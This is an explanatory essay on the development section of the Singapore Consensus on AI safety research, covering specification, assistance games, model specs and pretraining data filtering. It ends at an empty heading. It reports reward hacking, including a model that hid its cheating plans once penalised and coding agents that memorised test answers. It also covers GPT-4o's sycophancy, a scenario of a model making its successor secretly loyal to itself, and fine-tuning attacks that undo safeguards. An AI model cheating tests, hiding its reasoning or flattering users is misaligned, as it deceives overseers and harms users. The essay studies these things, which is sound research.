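# Specify, build, verify: the development section of the Singapore Consensus on AI safety research

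## The Singapore Consensus: who drafted it, what its frame means and how it was received

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) lists open technical problems in AI safety. It came out of a conference in Singapore on 26 April 2025, was published the following month and was revised in July 2026. It deals only with general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can perform, or be adapted to perform, a wide range of tasks. The term covers chatbots and agents that plan and act on a computer with little supervision. The drafters leave out policy research, and they write that technical work on such systems is necessary but not sufficient for safety.

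The Singapore Consensus sorts the research into three areas. Risk assessment means finding out how likely and how severe a harm would be. Development means building a system that behaves as intended. Control means monitoring the system once it exists and intervening where needed. Development follows three steps, in an order the drafters took from safety engineering: specifying the behaviour, designing a system that meets the specification, and then verifying that it does.

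### The drafters and their method

An eight-member planning committee wrote the first version. Five of its members worked in North America: Yoshua Bengio and Tegan Maharaj at the Quebec AI institute Mila, Stuart Russell and Dawn Song at Berkeley, and Max Tegmark at MIT. Xue Lan and Zhang Ya-Qin came from Tsinghua University in Beijing, and Luke Ong from Nanyang Technological University in Singapore. They drew mainly on the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence on AI risk chaired by Bengio and backed by 33 governments. They also used about a dozen existing research agendas, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the US standards agency NIST.

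The committee sent this consultation draft to everyone attending the conference, where more than 100 participants from 11 countries discussed it. The draft then went through several rounds of revision based on written comments and the conference discussions. Five writing coordinators, including two from the host government, handled the text: Tegmark, Sören Mindermann of Mila, Stephen Casper of MIT, and Vanessa Wilfred and Wan Sie Lee of the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), Singapore's media regulator.

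The contributors include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, people from government safety institutes in Britain, Japan, Korea and Singapore, and researchers from the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. All of them contributed as individuals, so their participation does not commit their employers, whose views may differ.

Song and colleagues describe a document designed to bring together points of broad consensus after repeated comment. They describe no vote, threshold of agreement or ranking of the priorities. The Singapore Conference on AI's web page, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, states a similarly modest aim, to identify research areas "that are broadly agreed to be valuable". The safest reading of "consensus" is that an item is in the text because the drafters judged that a varied group of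 experts thought it worth studying. This kind of agreement is fairly easy to reach, because people who would disagree about how to divide a budget can all accept a longer list.

Researchers can also agree on what to study while disagreeing deeply about the danger. Song and colleagues quote the International AI Safety Report on loss of control, the scenario in which AI systems come to operate outside human control with no clear way to regain it. According to the report, some experts consider this implausible within the next several years, while others consider it likely. Song and colleagues recommend research on it, partly because opinion is so divided.

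### Four terms and a smoke alarm

The drafters use four terms from systems engineering, and a household smoke alarm is enough to tell them apart.

A *specification* defines specifically how a system should behave. A smoke alarm's specification might require it to sound within thirty seconds once smoke reaches a certain density, and to run for a year on one battery. Engineers then choose a sensor and a circuit that ought to meet these requirements. *Verification* means giving reasons or guarantees that the product meets the specification. For example, the engineers put the alarm in a chamber, let in smoke and time how long it takes to sound.

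Now suppose the alarm passes every chamber test but also goes off whenever someone makes toast, and after a week the family takes the battery out. Verification succeeded because the specification didn't mention toast. The alarm still fails *validation*, which means checking that the specification and the finished system serve the needs of users, developers or society. Someone could have caught the mistake before the alarm was built, by reading the specification and thinking of kitchens, or afterwards, by trying the alarm in a real kitchen.

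*Assurance* is the whole process of determining whether the alarm performs as intended, from writing the specification to the last test. Song and colleagues use a fifth word, *validity*, only for measurements. The validity of a smoke test, for example, depends on whether the smoke in the test chamber resembles smoke from a burning sofa. They say they needed to fix some meanings because the literature uses the same words in incompatible ways, and they don't claim that their definitions are better than other people's.

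### Where the frame came from

The distinction between verification and validation is much older than current AI. The software engineer Barry Boehm framed verification as the question of whether we are building the product right, and validation as the question of whether we are building the right product. The usual reference is Boehm (1984), *Verifying and Validating Software Requirements and Design Specifications*.

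The questions reached AI safety in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016), which first appeared in *AI Magazine* in 2015. The article drew on discussions at a conference that year and was the basis of an open letter that collected more than 8,000 signatures. It divided research on robust AI into verification ("Did I build the system right?"), validity ("Did I build the right system?"), security, and control ("OK, I built the system wrong; can I fix it?"). The Consensus glossary repeats the first two questions word for word. Its development chapter also opens with the same warning from the computer scientists Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni, that society will reject autonomous agents unless there is a credible way to make them safe. Russell and Tegmark sat on the 2025 planning committee, which explains the continuity.

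The older article explains more precisely why the two questions differ. Russell and colleagues write that a verification theorem has the form "if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the behaviour satisfies requirements ψ". A system with a flawless proof can still go wrong. φ may be false in the real world, so that the proof does not apply, or the system may satisfy ψ and still do something nobody wanted. Their example of a bad ψ is an instruction to a robot vacuum cleaner to clean up as much dirt as possible. If the robot can empty its own container, its best plan is to keep dumping the dirt on the floor and cleaning it up again for ever. The requirement should have been about the state of the floor.

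To verify ψ itself, an engineer would need a formal definition of "desirable" to compare it with, and nobody has one. Validation therefore remains a matter of judgement, however much the mathematics of verification improves.

The terms shifted between 2015 and 2025. Verification used to mean proving that a system has certain formal properties, but Song and colleagues accept "qualitative or quantitative justifications or guarantees", which covers test results and arguments from a model's inner workings as well as proofs. Much more existing research therefore fits the third stage of development, but "verified" becomes a weaker claim. Security also no longer has its own heading, and resistance to attack is now mostly one of the properties that a developer should build in and test.

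### Where development ends and control begins

The drafters concede that development and control overlap, although the two look like successive stages. In their example, a company puts a separate filter in front of its language model to block questions about bioweapons. The filter could count as either development or control.

The caption that contains the example places it in "Area 2" on one view and "Area 1" on the other. This cannot be right, because area 1 is risk assessment, and a filter that blocks questions does not estimate the severity or likelihood of anything. The numbers would fit if development were area 1 and control were area 2, so they may be left over from an earlier draft.

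The definitions settle whether the filter counts as control or development without the numbers. If the system is the language model alone, the filter stands outside it, watches what goes in and intervenes, which is control as the glossary defines it. If the system includes both the model and the filter, the filter is a component that engineers designed so that the whole would meet its specification, and it belongs to development. The glossary supports the second view better, because it defines an AI system as one or more models combined with other components and lists content filters as an example of a component.

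A claim that a system meets its specification is incomplete until the developer has said what the system includes. Suppose the specification is that the system gives no help with bioweapons. The model and filter together might pass where the model alone would fail, so verifying the combination doesn't show whether the model meets the specification by itself. That may be good enough for a chatbot on the company's own servers, because users reach the model only through the filter. But anyone can download and modify the parameters of an open-weight model, and nothing obliges them to run the filter.

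In the 2026 edition, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) place methods applied before deployment under development and tools that act on a system afterwards under control. The filter is still hard to classify, since engineers build it before release but it operates only afterwards.

### What rivals could share

The people who drew up the list work for competing companies and live in competing states, so it matters which results they would share with one another. Song and colleagues point to "areas of mutual interest", by which they mean results and tools that a developer would gain from sharing widely, even with competitors. Their model is aviation, where Boeing and Airbus compete for orders but collaborate on safety information and standards. Their first example from AI is a carefully defined risk threshold, the point at which a measured danger demands action. In another example, a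 company that discovers that criminals worldwide could misuse a new system may want to warn others so that they can guard against it. Song and colleagues add that methods for drawing *more* dangerous abilities out of a system could be sensitive to share.

For this idea they cite *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025), which Bengio and Mindermann co-wrote. The paper begins with the risks a state takes by cooperating with a rival. Joint work might advance dangerous capabilities everywhere or help the rival catch up. It might also expose secrets about other strategic technology, such as the weak points of a power grid, or give a hostile partner a chance to do harm, for instance by planting a backdoor in a shared tool.

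Bucknall and colleagues then assess four kinds of safety research for those dangers. Mechanisms for verifying claims are less risky because they mostly confirm what one party has already stated. Shared protocols, such as a common standard for reporting incidents, are also less risky because they record what everyone already knows. Infrastructure is riskier because computers that run safety experiments can also train AI for weapons. Evaluations are riskier too, since a technique for eliciting a model's best performance in a test may also improve the model in use, and a test of cyberattack skills may reveal sensitive knowledge. They say states need not avoid cooperating on the two riskier kinds.

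All this rests on argument and precedent, including the American decision in the early 1960s to share with the Soviet Union the basic design of locks that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonation. The locks were simple enough to explain without giving away anything else about the weapons. Whether an AI safety technique can be shared as easily without giving away the technology around it has to be settled case by case.

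The Consensus goes further than its source. Song and colleagues name verification mechanisms, risk-management standards and risk evaluations as promising areas for cooperation, but Bucknall and colleagues place risk evaluations among the harder areas. Bucknall and colleagues see limited risk in building benchmarks together, and little in testing whether models produce false or biased content. They see more risk in sharing tests for cyberattack or weapons-related skills, which matter most for catastrophic misuse. The 2026 edition defines mutual interest more cautiously, as covering work on which developers have "minimal downside risks in collaborating", though low risk alone does not give developers a reason to share.

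Bucknall and colleagues use "verification" for any technical procedure that certifies a claim about an AI system or the resources behind it, including a claim that a state is keeping to an international agreement. If two governments agreed to cap the computing power of any training run, an inspector could establish that a data centre stayed under the cap without learning whether the model trained there behaves safely, and a developer could show that its model meets a demanding specification even though training it broke the cap. The argument that verification is safe to share fits the inspector's check better than the developer's, because the inspector only confirms a claim that has already been made. Bucknall and colleagues note that formal checks on a system's behaviour could uncover properties its developers did not know about. Their finding therefore only partly supports sharing research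 on the third stage of development.

### Reception and the second edition

The Singapore AI Safety Institute announced the document on 8 May 2025 in a short notice, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025). Davies's Euronews article, *There is a global consensus for AI safety despite Paris Summit backlash*, contrasted it with the AI summit in Paris that February, where the United States and Britain had declined to sign a joint declaration. Tegmark told Davies that Paris had left "a misimpression that people don't agree about AI safety". He said companies had sent people to Singapore because they could share safety concerns without sharing their "secret sauce". Xue Lan called the synthesis a promising sign in an era of geopolitical fragmentation. Both men had sat on the planning committee, so neither was an outside judge. Davies also reports Tegmark's view that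 governments and technology firms agree on AI safety, but the document cannot establish this because its contributors spoke only for themselves.

Other coverage was mostly summary. The Decoder's *100 experts call for more research into the control of AI systems* is a fair digest that emphasises oversight and cooperation between competitors. *Strengthening global AI Safety*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, presents the host's view; the OECD disclaims the opinions in it, and IMDA staff wrote it. They describe the Consensus as a "globally aligned research roadmap" and argue that research done elsewhere should take account of the needs of regions such as Southeast Asia, a point the Consensus itself hardly touches.

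Independent assessment is hard to find in English-language news and research papers, though there may be more in Chinese. Its absence is hard to interpret, because a list that obliges nobody to do anything gives few people a reason to attack it. The most pointed reservation is in the 2026 edition itself, which says that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that better methods will not be enough without stronger incentives for developers to use them.

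On a panel during the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, named an updated Consensus and better testing tools as priorities for the coming year, according to Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026). Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, also spoke on the panel. He said the main danger was the race between leading laboratories and called for a slowdown, which a list of technical research cannot bring about.

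The second meeting took place in Singapore on 18 and 19 May 2026, with more than 100 participants from 13 countries. IMDA's *International Scientific Exchange 2026* lists growing misuse and the expected spread of AI agents among the reasons for an update. In *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the International Scientific Exchange*, Teo (2026) welcomed "offers of funding" for research that the Consensus prioritises. She named no funder or sum, so it is not yet clear how much funding the document has attracted.

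All eight planners of the 2025 edition sit on the fourteen-member steering committee for the 2026 edition. The newcomers include Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and three people from Chinese organisations: Brian Tse of Concordia AI, Andrew Yao of the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory. The contributors include staff of Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance and Huawei; the 2025 list had nobody from those companies. Their participation matters for a document about shared priorities because Chinese developers now make many of the strongest open-weight models.

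The largest structural change is a fourth area, societal resilience, which covers preparing institutions and infrastructure for the failures and misuse that prevention does not stop. In 2025 this was a subsection of control. Bengio and colleagues made it a separate area because they thought the growth in incidents had shown that prevention alone was not enough. They also added a companion report on managing the risks of AI agents, and a guide that sorts the research by policy problem, from cyberattacks to child safety, and identifies the directions that experts judge most urgent. The guide comes closer to setting priorities than anything in the 2025 text, though Bengio and colleagues again describe rounds of feedback and no vote. Development is still the second area, with the same three stages in the same order.

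## Specification and validation: saying what the system should do

Song and colleagues sort the research priorities for this stage by whether the system has one stakeholder or many. With one stakeholder, such as a single user, developers need automated stand-ins that judge as the person would. They must also avoid reward hacking (scoring well on a measure without achieving its purpose), set boundaries for requests that could serve good or bad ends, find loopholes in the specification, and handle preferences that conflict or change. With many stakeholders, they must also balance competing preferences, stress-test the specification in unusual conditions, and respect ethics and the law.

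Much of the difficulty arises because a modern AI system usually has two specifications, one that people write in words and a score that training pushes the system to maximise. The score reflects the words imperfectly. Nobody can read and rate the millions of answers a model produces in training, so developers commonly train a second model to predict human ratings and use its predictions as the score. The main system then learns any systematic error in those predictions. In one of Song and colleagues' examples, a chatbot trained to give answers that users approve of learns to pander to their opinions.

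### Ten tests and a lookup table

Suppose a developer wants a program that gives the day of the week for any date. She writes ten tests, each a date with its correct weekday, shows them to a coding agent and rewards it for every test its program passes. The agent writes a program that only stores the ten dates and their weekdays, so it passes every test but cannot give the weekday for any other date.

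If the written specification is "pass these ten tests", the program meets it but fails validation, because nobody needed a program that handles only ten dates. If the developer specified that it should work for any date, the program also breaks the written specification, and her mistake was to treat ten visible tests as enough to verify the program.

Song and colleagues report a case from OpenAI, which the 2026 edition credits to Baker and colleagues. A model looked for weaknesses in the way its programming work was scored, wrote "let's hack", and found solutions that passed the tests without solving the intended problems. OpenAI then trained the model to avoid such plans, but it learned to disguise them. Like the tests, the penalty didn't match what OpenAI wanted. OpenAI wanted a model that didn't cheat, but it penalised only visible plans to cheat, which a model can avoid by writing more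 discreetly. When a model hides its plans, the developer also loses a useful warning, though how far anyone can trust a model's written reasoning is a question for verification.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) tries to measure the problem with 30 programming tasks, from a data parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. Each agent received a written specification and a set of visible tests that checked features one at a time. Hidden tests then combined the features. In the database task, the visible tests covered joining tables and grouping rows separately, and a hidden test required both in one query. The specification called for such combinations, so a program written competently and in good faith should pass both sets.

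Almost every agent scored nearly perfectly on the visible tests, but Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, scored roughly 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the hidden ones. The largest gap between visible and hidden scores was 21 points for tasks with reference solutions under 10,000 lines, and 100 points for those above 25,000 lines. One agent's 2,900-line "compiler" was really a table of memorised test inputs.

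Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, which is probably too strong. An agent that tried to make the parts work together and failed would leave the same gap, and weaker models did show larger gaps. But a developer who sees only the visible tests is equally misled whether the agent cheated or failed.

### Learning what one person wants

A developer could build an AI that is uncertain about what the user wants and tries to find out, instead of fixing the score in advance. Song and colleagues point to "assistance games" as a way to do this. The formal definition comes from *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), co-written by Stuart Russell, one of the planners of the Consensus.

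The game has two players, a human and an AI, who act in a shared environment. When the environment is in state s, the human takes action a_H and the AI takes action a_R, both receive the same reward:

r(s, a_H, a_R; θ)

The parameter θ stands for what the human wants, which only the human knows. It stays fixed throughout the game, and the AI starts with a probability for each possible value. Both players try to maximise the expected total reward, usually with later rewards counting for less. Sharing the reward gives the human a reason to teach and the AI a reason to learn, though nobody programmed either as a separate goal.

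In the version set out in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), the human moves first and the AI sees the move before choosing its own. The AI multiplies its old probability for each θ by the chance that a person with that θ would have made that move, then rescales the results to add up to one.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public account of how its models should behave, describes a misunderstanding in which a user asks the assistant to clean up the desktop and it deletes all the files. Suppose an AI gives a 60% chance that the user wants the files sorted and a 40% chance that the user wants them deleted. It then sees the user drag one file into a folder called "Archive". Someone who wanted sorting would do this 80% of the time, and someone who wanted deletion 10% of the time. The probability that the user wants sorting therefore rises to (0.6 × 0.8) / (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4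 × 0.1) = 0.48 / 0.52, or about 92%.

In this example, the reward for sorting is 1 if the user wanted it and 0 if not. The reward for deleting is 1 if the user wanted it and −10 if not. The AI can also ask first and then do what the user wants, for a reward of 0.9 (1 minus 0.1 for asking). Before the user moves the file, the expected reward is 0.6 for sorting and −5.6 for deleting, so the AI should ask. Afterwards, the expected reward for sorting is about 0.92, so the AI should sort without asking.

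All this depends on a correct model of the human. If this user always gathers files into one folder before deleting them, the move is equally likely whichever wish the user has, so the probability stays at 60% and the AI should still ask. An AI that kept using the original figures would be overconfident.

The 2025 text warns, in a separate entry, that existing approaches assume a person has fixed and consistent preferences. The 2026 edition makes this a direct objection to assistance games. Citing Carroll and colleagues and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, it says that preferences may be malleable, constructed or incomplete, in which case it is unclear what the user's "true goals" are.

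The first problem is that preferences are malleable. A news assistant might gradually turn a reader who values long reports into one who enjoys quick outrage, which is easier to supply. The assistant has then done well by the reader's new preferences but badly by the old ones. The game represents preferences with a single θ, so it cannot determine which set to use. Carroll and colleagues compared several possible answers in 2024 and found that each either left room for unwanted influence or made the AI too cautious.

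Incomplete preferences are a problem even when they don't change. Someone torn between becoming a musician and becoming a lawyer may remain torn when the law firm adds £1,000 to its offer. If the person had valued the two careers equally, the extra money would have decided it. But the reward r is a real number, and any two real numbers are either equal or ranked, so no such reward function can represent this person's preferences.

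Assistance games therefore look most useful where someone has a clear goal that the AI doesn't know, as with the desktop. They help much less with specifying an AI companion that talks to someone every day for a year and may change what that person wants.

### Boundaries and loopholes

Even a user with clear wishes may want something dangerous. Song and colleagues give the example of biology lab protocols, some of which serve both harmless and harmful experiments. A rule about the content of an answer can't separate these uses, so the developer must either guess the user's purpose or accept that a strict rule will turn away some students and a lax one will help some attackers. The 2026 edition acknowledges that safe design will always sacrifice some useful capability.

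This becomes harder when a user breaks a harmful project into steps that each look innocent and asks for them separately. A specification that covers one answer at a time would permit every step. Extending it to whole conversations helps, but the user can move to a new account or another company's model.

Song and colleagues want researchers to search for such loopholes systematically by attacking the specification itself, as testers already attack finished systems. They return to the idea when they discuss multiple stakeholders, raising the concern of *reward tampering*, in which a system interferes with the process that evaluates it. They say recent language models have shown early examples of this. In the weekday example, the agent would rewrite the ten tests so that any program passed.

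### When three people disagree

Disagreement between people about how AI should behave is, according to both editions, "a fundamentally unsolvable problem". A small election shows what is right about this. Three people must choose how a shared assistant responds to requests for a certain lab protocol:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | full answer | outline | refusal |
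| Ben | outline | refusal | full answer |
| Chandra | refusal | full answer | outline |

Chandra would rather refuse, but thinks a vague outline is the option most likely to cause an accident. Ana and Chandra prefer a full answer to an outline, Ana and Ben prefer an outline to a refusal, and Ben and Chandra prefer a refusal to a full answer. So whichever policy the group adopts, a majority would prefer another. Awarding two points for a first choice and one for a second doesn't help, since each policy gets three points.

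The votes alone can't single out one policy here as the group's will, but the group can still decide by a procedure its members accept. Song and colleagues mention voting as an accepted way of resolving disagreements and call for similar processes in AI. Conitzer and colleagues argued in 2024 that developers should use social choice theory, the study of collective decisions, to choose whose feedback to collect and how to combine it. The same year, Sorensen and colleagues described models that present a range of reasonable views or adapt to a chosen one. Adapting to each user resolves many disputes, such as those over tone, but it can't resolve this one because a dangerous protocol may harm someone who never used the assistant.

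Procedures also give power to whoever designs them. If the three first choose between a full answer and an outline, and then between the winner and a refusal, the refusal wins. If they start with the outline against the refusal, the full answer wins, so whoever sets the order can pick the result without changing any votes. The 2026 edition warns of "pluralism washing", in which technical methods for including more views fail to address bias and unequal power in the AI industry, or distract from them. For example, a company could poll thousands of people with a flawless method and still decide alone which questions to ask and whether to follow the answers.

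Song and colleagues also ask how a specification can respect the law and how autonomous systems can learn to follow it. One advantage of law is that a society has already settled on it through a recognised procedure. But laws differ between countries and permit much unpleasant conduct, so a developer still has to make many ethical choices.

### What developers publish

Some companies now publish their choices. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a "chain of command" for conflicting instructions. Since September 2025 the order has been root, system, developer, user and guideline, from highest to lowest. Users and developers can override defaults, so a user who asks for an insulting "roast" will generally get one, but they can't override hard rules, such as the one against helping to make a bomb. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the 18 August 2026 revision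 of the Model Spec clarified how models should relate to teenagers and handle false premises, and added a section on being clear about capabilities and limits.

The chain of command avoids voting cycles by ranking the parties instead of balancing them. This settles disputes between a developer and a user, but OpenAI ranks highest, and people outside the conversation depend on the rules it writes on their behalf.

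Anthropic relies more on judgement. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which lists several Claude models as co-authors, describes the values and behaviour the company intends for Claude. It replaced a 2023 version, partly because Claude struggled to apply the old guidelines to new situations, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic releases new AI 'constitution' for Claude* (2026). Anthropic kept some hard constraints, including a ban on help with bioweapons, and uses the text to generate training data and rank responses, as Azar reported in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (2026). The legal scholar Yuval Shany objects, in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, that the text is hard for the public to use and that Anthropic should have written a more accessible version. This matters for validation because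 people can't easily judge whether a specification serves them if they can't follow it.

### An update that users liked

A published document doesn't control which behaviour training rewards, as OpenAI found in April 2025. It released an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, that was markedly sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, reinforced their negative emotions and urged them towards impulsive actions. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explains that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other changes. Together, these changes seem to have weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

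The automated evaluations generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, and the company gave more weight to the evaluations and user trial than to the testers' concerns and launched the update. It began withdrawing the update three days after completing the rollout, and later called the launch the wrong decision.

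The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, so the model failed verification against that document. It did well on the measures OpenAI relied on, but those measures failed validation because a reply can please someone today and still be bad for them. The testers' unease was the best validation evidence available before launch. OpenAI has since promised to let such doubts block a release even when the metrics look good. *SpecEval* (2025) argues that outsiders should check whether models follow their developers' specifications.

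*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) reports OpenAI's own test of how well its models comply with its Model Spec. Across 596 prompts, GPT-4o complied in 72% of cases, GPT-5 Thinking in 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%. The improvement since GPT-4o is encouraging, but the prompts are everyday requests, not attempts to trick the model. GPT-5 Thinking also graded the responses, which may have inflated its own score.

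### Testing the document itself

Compliance scores are of little use if the specification contradicts itself. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for contradictions on a large scale by having AI models write requests that forced a choice between two values from a list of 3,307. In one request, a user about to address a company board demands a paragraph promising, without caveats, that moving to cloud computing will halve IT costs. Doing as the user asks conflicts with giving sound business advice.

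Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered more than 300,000 such requests. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 6 for how strongly it favoured each value, and Zhang and colleagues measured how much the scores varied. More than 70,000 requests produced substantial disagreement across most of the models.

They reasoned that if five OpenAI models trained towards the same document give very different answers, at least one should comply with it. If none does, the document may be impossible to satisfy. They had three AI judges compare the answers with the Model Spec. By majority vote, the judges faulted all five models on 0.7% of requests in the band with the least disagreement and 9.7% in the band with the most. Some of these cases exposed real conflicts in the Model Spec, such as between the instruction to assume good intentions and the rules against risky information.

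The judges disagreed a good deal, with a kappa of 0.42, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Some of the "violations" may therefore be errors of judgement, although the judges often split because they read the same principle differently, which is a sign of loose wording. Zhang and colleagues also chose requests that force conflicts between principles, so their percentages don't measure how often ordinary users meet one. The method can also miss problems where the models agree. For example, all the OpenAI models refused to write an essay against vaccines, although the Model Spec said no topic was off limits. The method works well for finding passages to rewrite, but it can't settle which value should take priority.

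### What changed in 2026

The 2026 edition no longer has separate entries for loopholes and stress-testing, even though Zhang and colleagues had just shown that the work could be done at scale. It also merges the single- and multi-stakeholder lists, and combines competing preferences with ethics and law under "pluralistic and legal alignment". Changing preferences no longer have their own entry and appear only as the objection to assistance games. The edition keeps the "let's hack" case but drops the sentence about the model learning to disguise its plans.

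The additions come largely from experience with deployed systems. Bengio and colleagues call published specifications an emerging best practice, and write that sycophancy has led to psychosis, mental health crises and suicide among users. Their guide for policymakers lists methods to prevent and measure sycophancy among the priorities for mental health and consumer protection.

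## Design: building a system that meets the specification

An engineer can calculate how thick a bridge's girders must be from the load the bridge has to carry. Nobody can design a neural network this way. A language model, for example, consists of billions of numbers called parameters, and no known calculation leads from "don't help anyone build a weapon" to the right values for them. Developers instead run a training process that adjusts the parameters until the model does well on its training data, then test the model to find out how it behaves.

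Developers choose the data, the training signal and the components around the model, and most research priorities for this stage concern those choices. Song and colleagues begin with pretraining, in which a model gains most of its knowledge by learning to predict text from a vast collection. Post-training then shapes how the model uses that knowledge. A few programmes aim to build systems with guaranteed safety, but the verification stage must establish whether such guarantees hold.

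### Filtering the training data

A developer who doesn't want a model to know something can try to remove it from the pretraining data. In May 2025, Song and colleagues treated this mainly as an open problem, because the data sets are huge and multilingual and filters make mistakes. That August, *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues) reported a large test of filtering meant to produce a model that knew ordinary biology but not the parts most relevant to weapons.

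The filter first searches every document for terms that an AI model extracted from about 24,000 texts on sensitive biology. About 92% of documents pass this check. A small classifier, trained partly on examples labelled by experts, then selects which of the rest to remove. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used to train the model.

O'Brien and colleagues trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). For the strictest version, they skipped the classifier and removed every document the term search flagged. They tested the models on biology questions related to weapons but harmless in themselves. When the models had to judge each possible answer separately, the filtered ones did about as well as chance. Their scores in other subjects weren't noticeably lower.

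An open-weight model must also resist attempts to add the missing knowledge through further training, or fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning their filtered models on the kind of text the filter had removed. The models resisted for up to 10,000 training steps and about 300 million tokens. The 2026 edition puts this at more than 10 times the resistance of safeguards added after pretraining. One of those safeguards, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous topics. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles undid circuit breaking but did not increase the filtered models' knowledge of those topics.

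Ten thousand steps of training would not cost an attacker much. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that an attacker who already had suitable text could reverse the safeguard for under $100. O'Brien and colleagues agree that computing power is not a major obstacle, but expect the text to be harder to get. The public data sets and tests they used cost over $200,000 to make, and genuinely dangerous material might be harder to assemble.

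How well that defence works depends on the topic. Maiwald and colleagues removed viral proteins from the training data of models that learn from protein sequences instead of words. The models became worse at predictions about viruses and stayed about as good at other predictions. Fine-tuning on the missing sequences restored the lost ability for about $80, even in the largest model. Those sequences are in public databases, so an attacker could get them.

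O'Brien and colleagues also found that their filtered models answered well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer, such as one a search tool might supply. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied passages. They also tried teaching the models false information about the dangerous topic, as the 2025 Consensus suggested, but this often raised the filtered models' scores on the biology questions.

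Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried to make filtering stronger by removing individual tokens instead of whole documents, which keeps the useful parts of a mixed text. They used medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 7,000 times less computing power. When they filtered whole documents, the factor was only about 30. Both methods worked better as models grew, which is encouraging because the models that matter most are far larger.

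*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) also used the removed documents. Every 50 steps, training took one step in reverse on medical text, making the model worse at predicting it. At about 1 billion parameters, an attacker then needed 2.1 million tokens of medical papers to bring the model up to the level of an unfiltered one, compared with 0.1 million after filtering alone.

The gain is twentyfold, but 2.1 million tokens is only about a ten-thousandth of the model's pretraining data. The 0.1 million for filtering alone is also far below O'Brien and colleagues' 300 million. The teams used different models, topics and tests of recovery, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, and nobody can yet give a standard figure for a filter's resistance.

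Filtering doesn't suit every kind of harm. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that it works best on whole fields of science or engineering, and has done poorly on toxic language and some niche topics. One attempt on gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, was ineffective. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise facts come from a few documents, which a filter can remove, whereas a model can pick up a tendency such as rudeness from almost anywhere. Filtering is harder still for cybersecurity, because defenders and attackers need much of the same knowledge.

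The 2026 edition recommends that developers share their filters, since no developer gains from having bioweapon protocols in its data. *Position* (2026), a paper on how alignment methods could serve censors, objects that the same technique can suppress any unwanted information. Whoever filters a public data set also influences the models other developers train on it, possibly without their knowledge. Publishing exactly what a shared filter removes would expose such abuse, but it could also point people to the dangerous material. As a precaution, O'Brien and colleagues withheld the documents they had removed.

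### What models read about AI

Song and colleagues noted that harmful pretraining data sometimes makes a model less safe and sometimes safer. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) studied one kind of pretraining data, text about AI. They trained four models that differed only in this text and gave them thousands of scenarios, each with two possible actions. In one scenario, a model designing its successor could make the successor loyal to its developers or secretly loyal to the model's own values.

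The model trained on ordinary web text chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. Removing most discussion of AI lowered the rate to 31%. Adding synthetic documents about misbehaving AI, roughly 1% of the data, raised it to 51%, while adding the same amount about well-behaved AI lowered it to 9%. On questions that had no matching documents, the documents about well-behaved AI lowered the rate from 40% to 6%, and those about misbehaving AI made no difference.

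The advantage remained after post-training. When the prompt also included an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model chose the misaligned action 34% of the time and the model trained on good examples chose it 9% of the time. But the model trained on extra stories of misbehaving AI also chose the misaligned action less often than the ordinary model. Perhaps bad behaviour is easier to train out of a model that has been trained on clear examples of it.

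These models are small by current standards, and choosing between two written options is much easier than passing up chances to misbehave during a long task. Still, the results suggest that removing bad examples is less effective than adding good ones, at least for shaping a model's tendencies.

Tice and colleagues had to train whole models to learn this, each taking about 20,000 chip-hours. Data attribution, which the 2026 edition adds as a priority, is meant to provide similar knowledge with less compute. It estimates how a particular output would change if one training example were given slightly more or less weight. Rathi and Radford filtered individual tokens partly because attribution studies had found that influence varies greatly within a single document.

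### Unlearning and open weights

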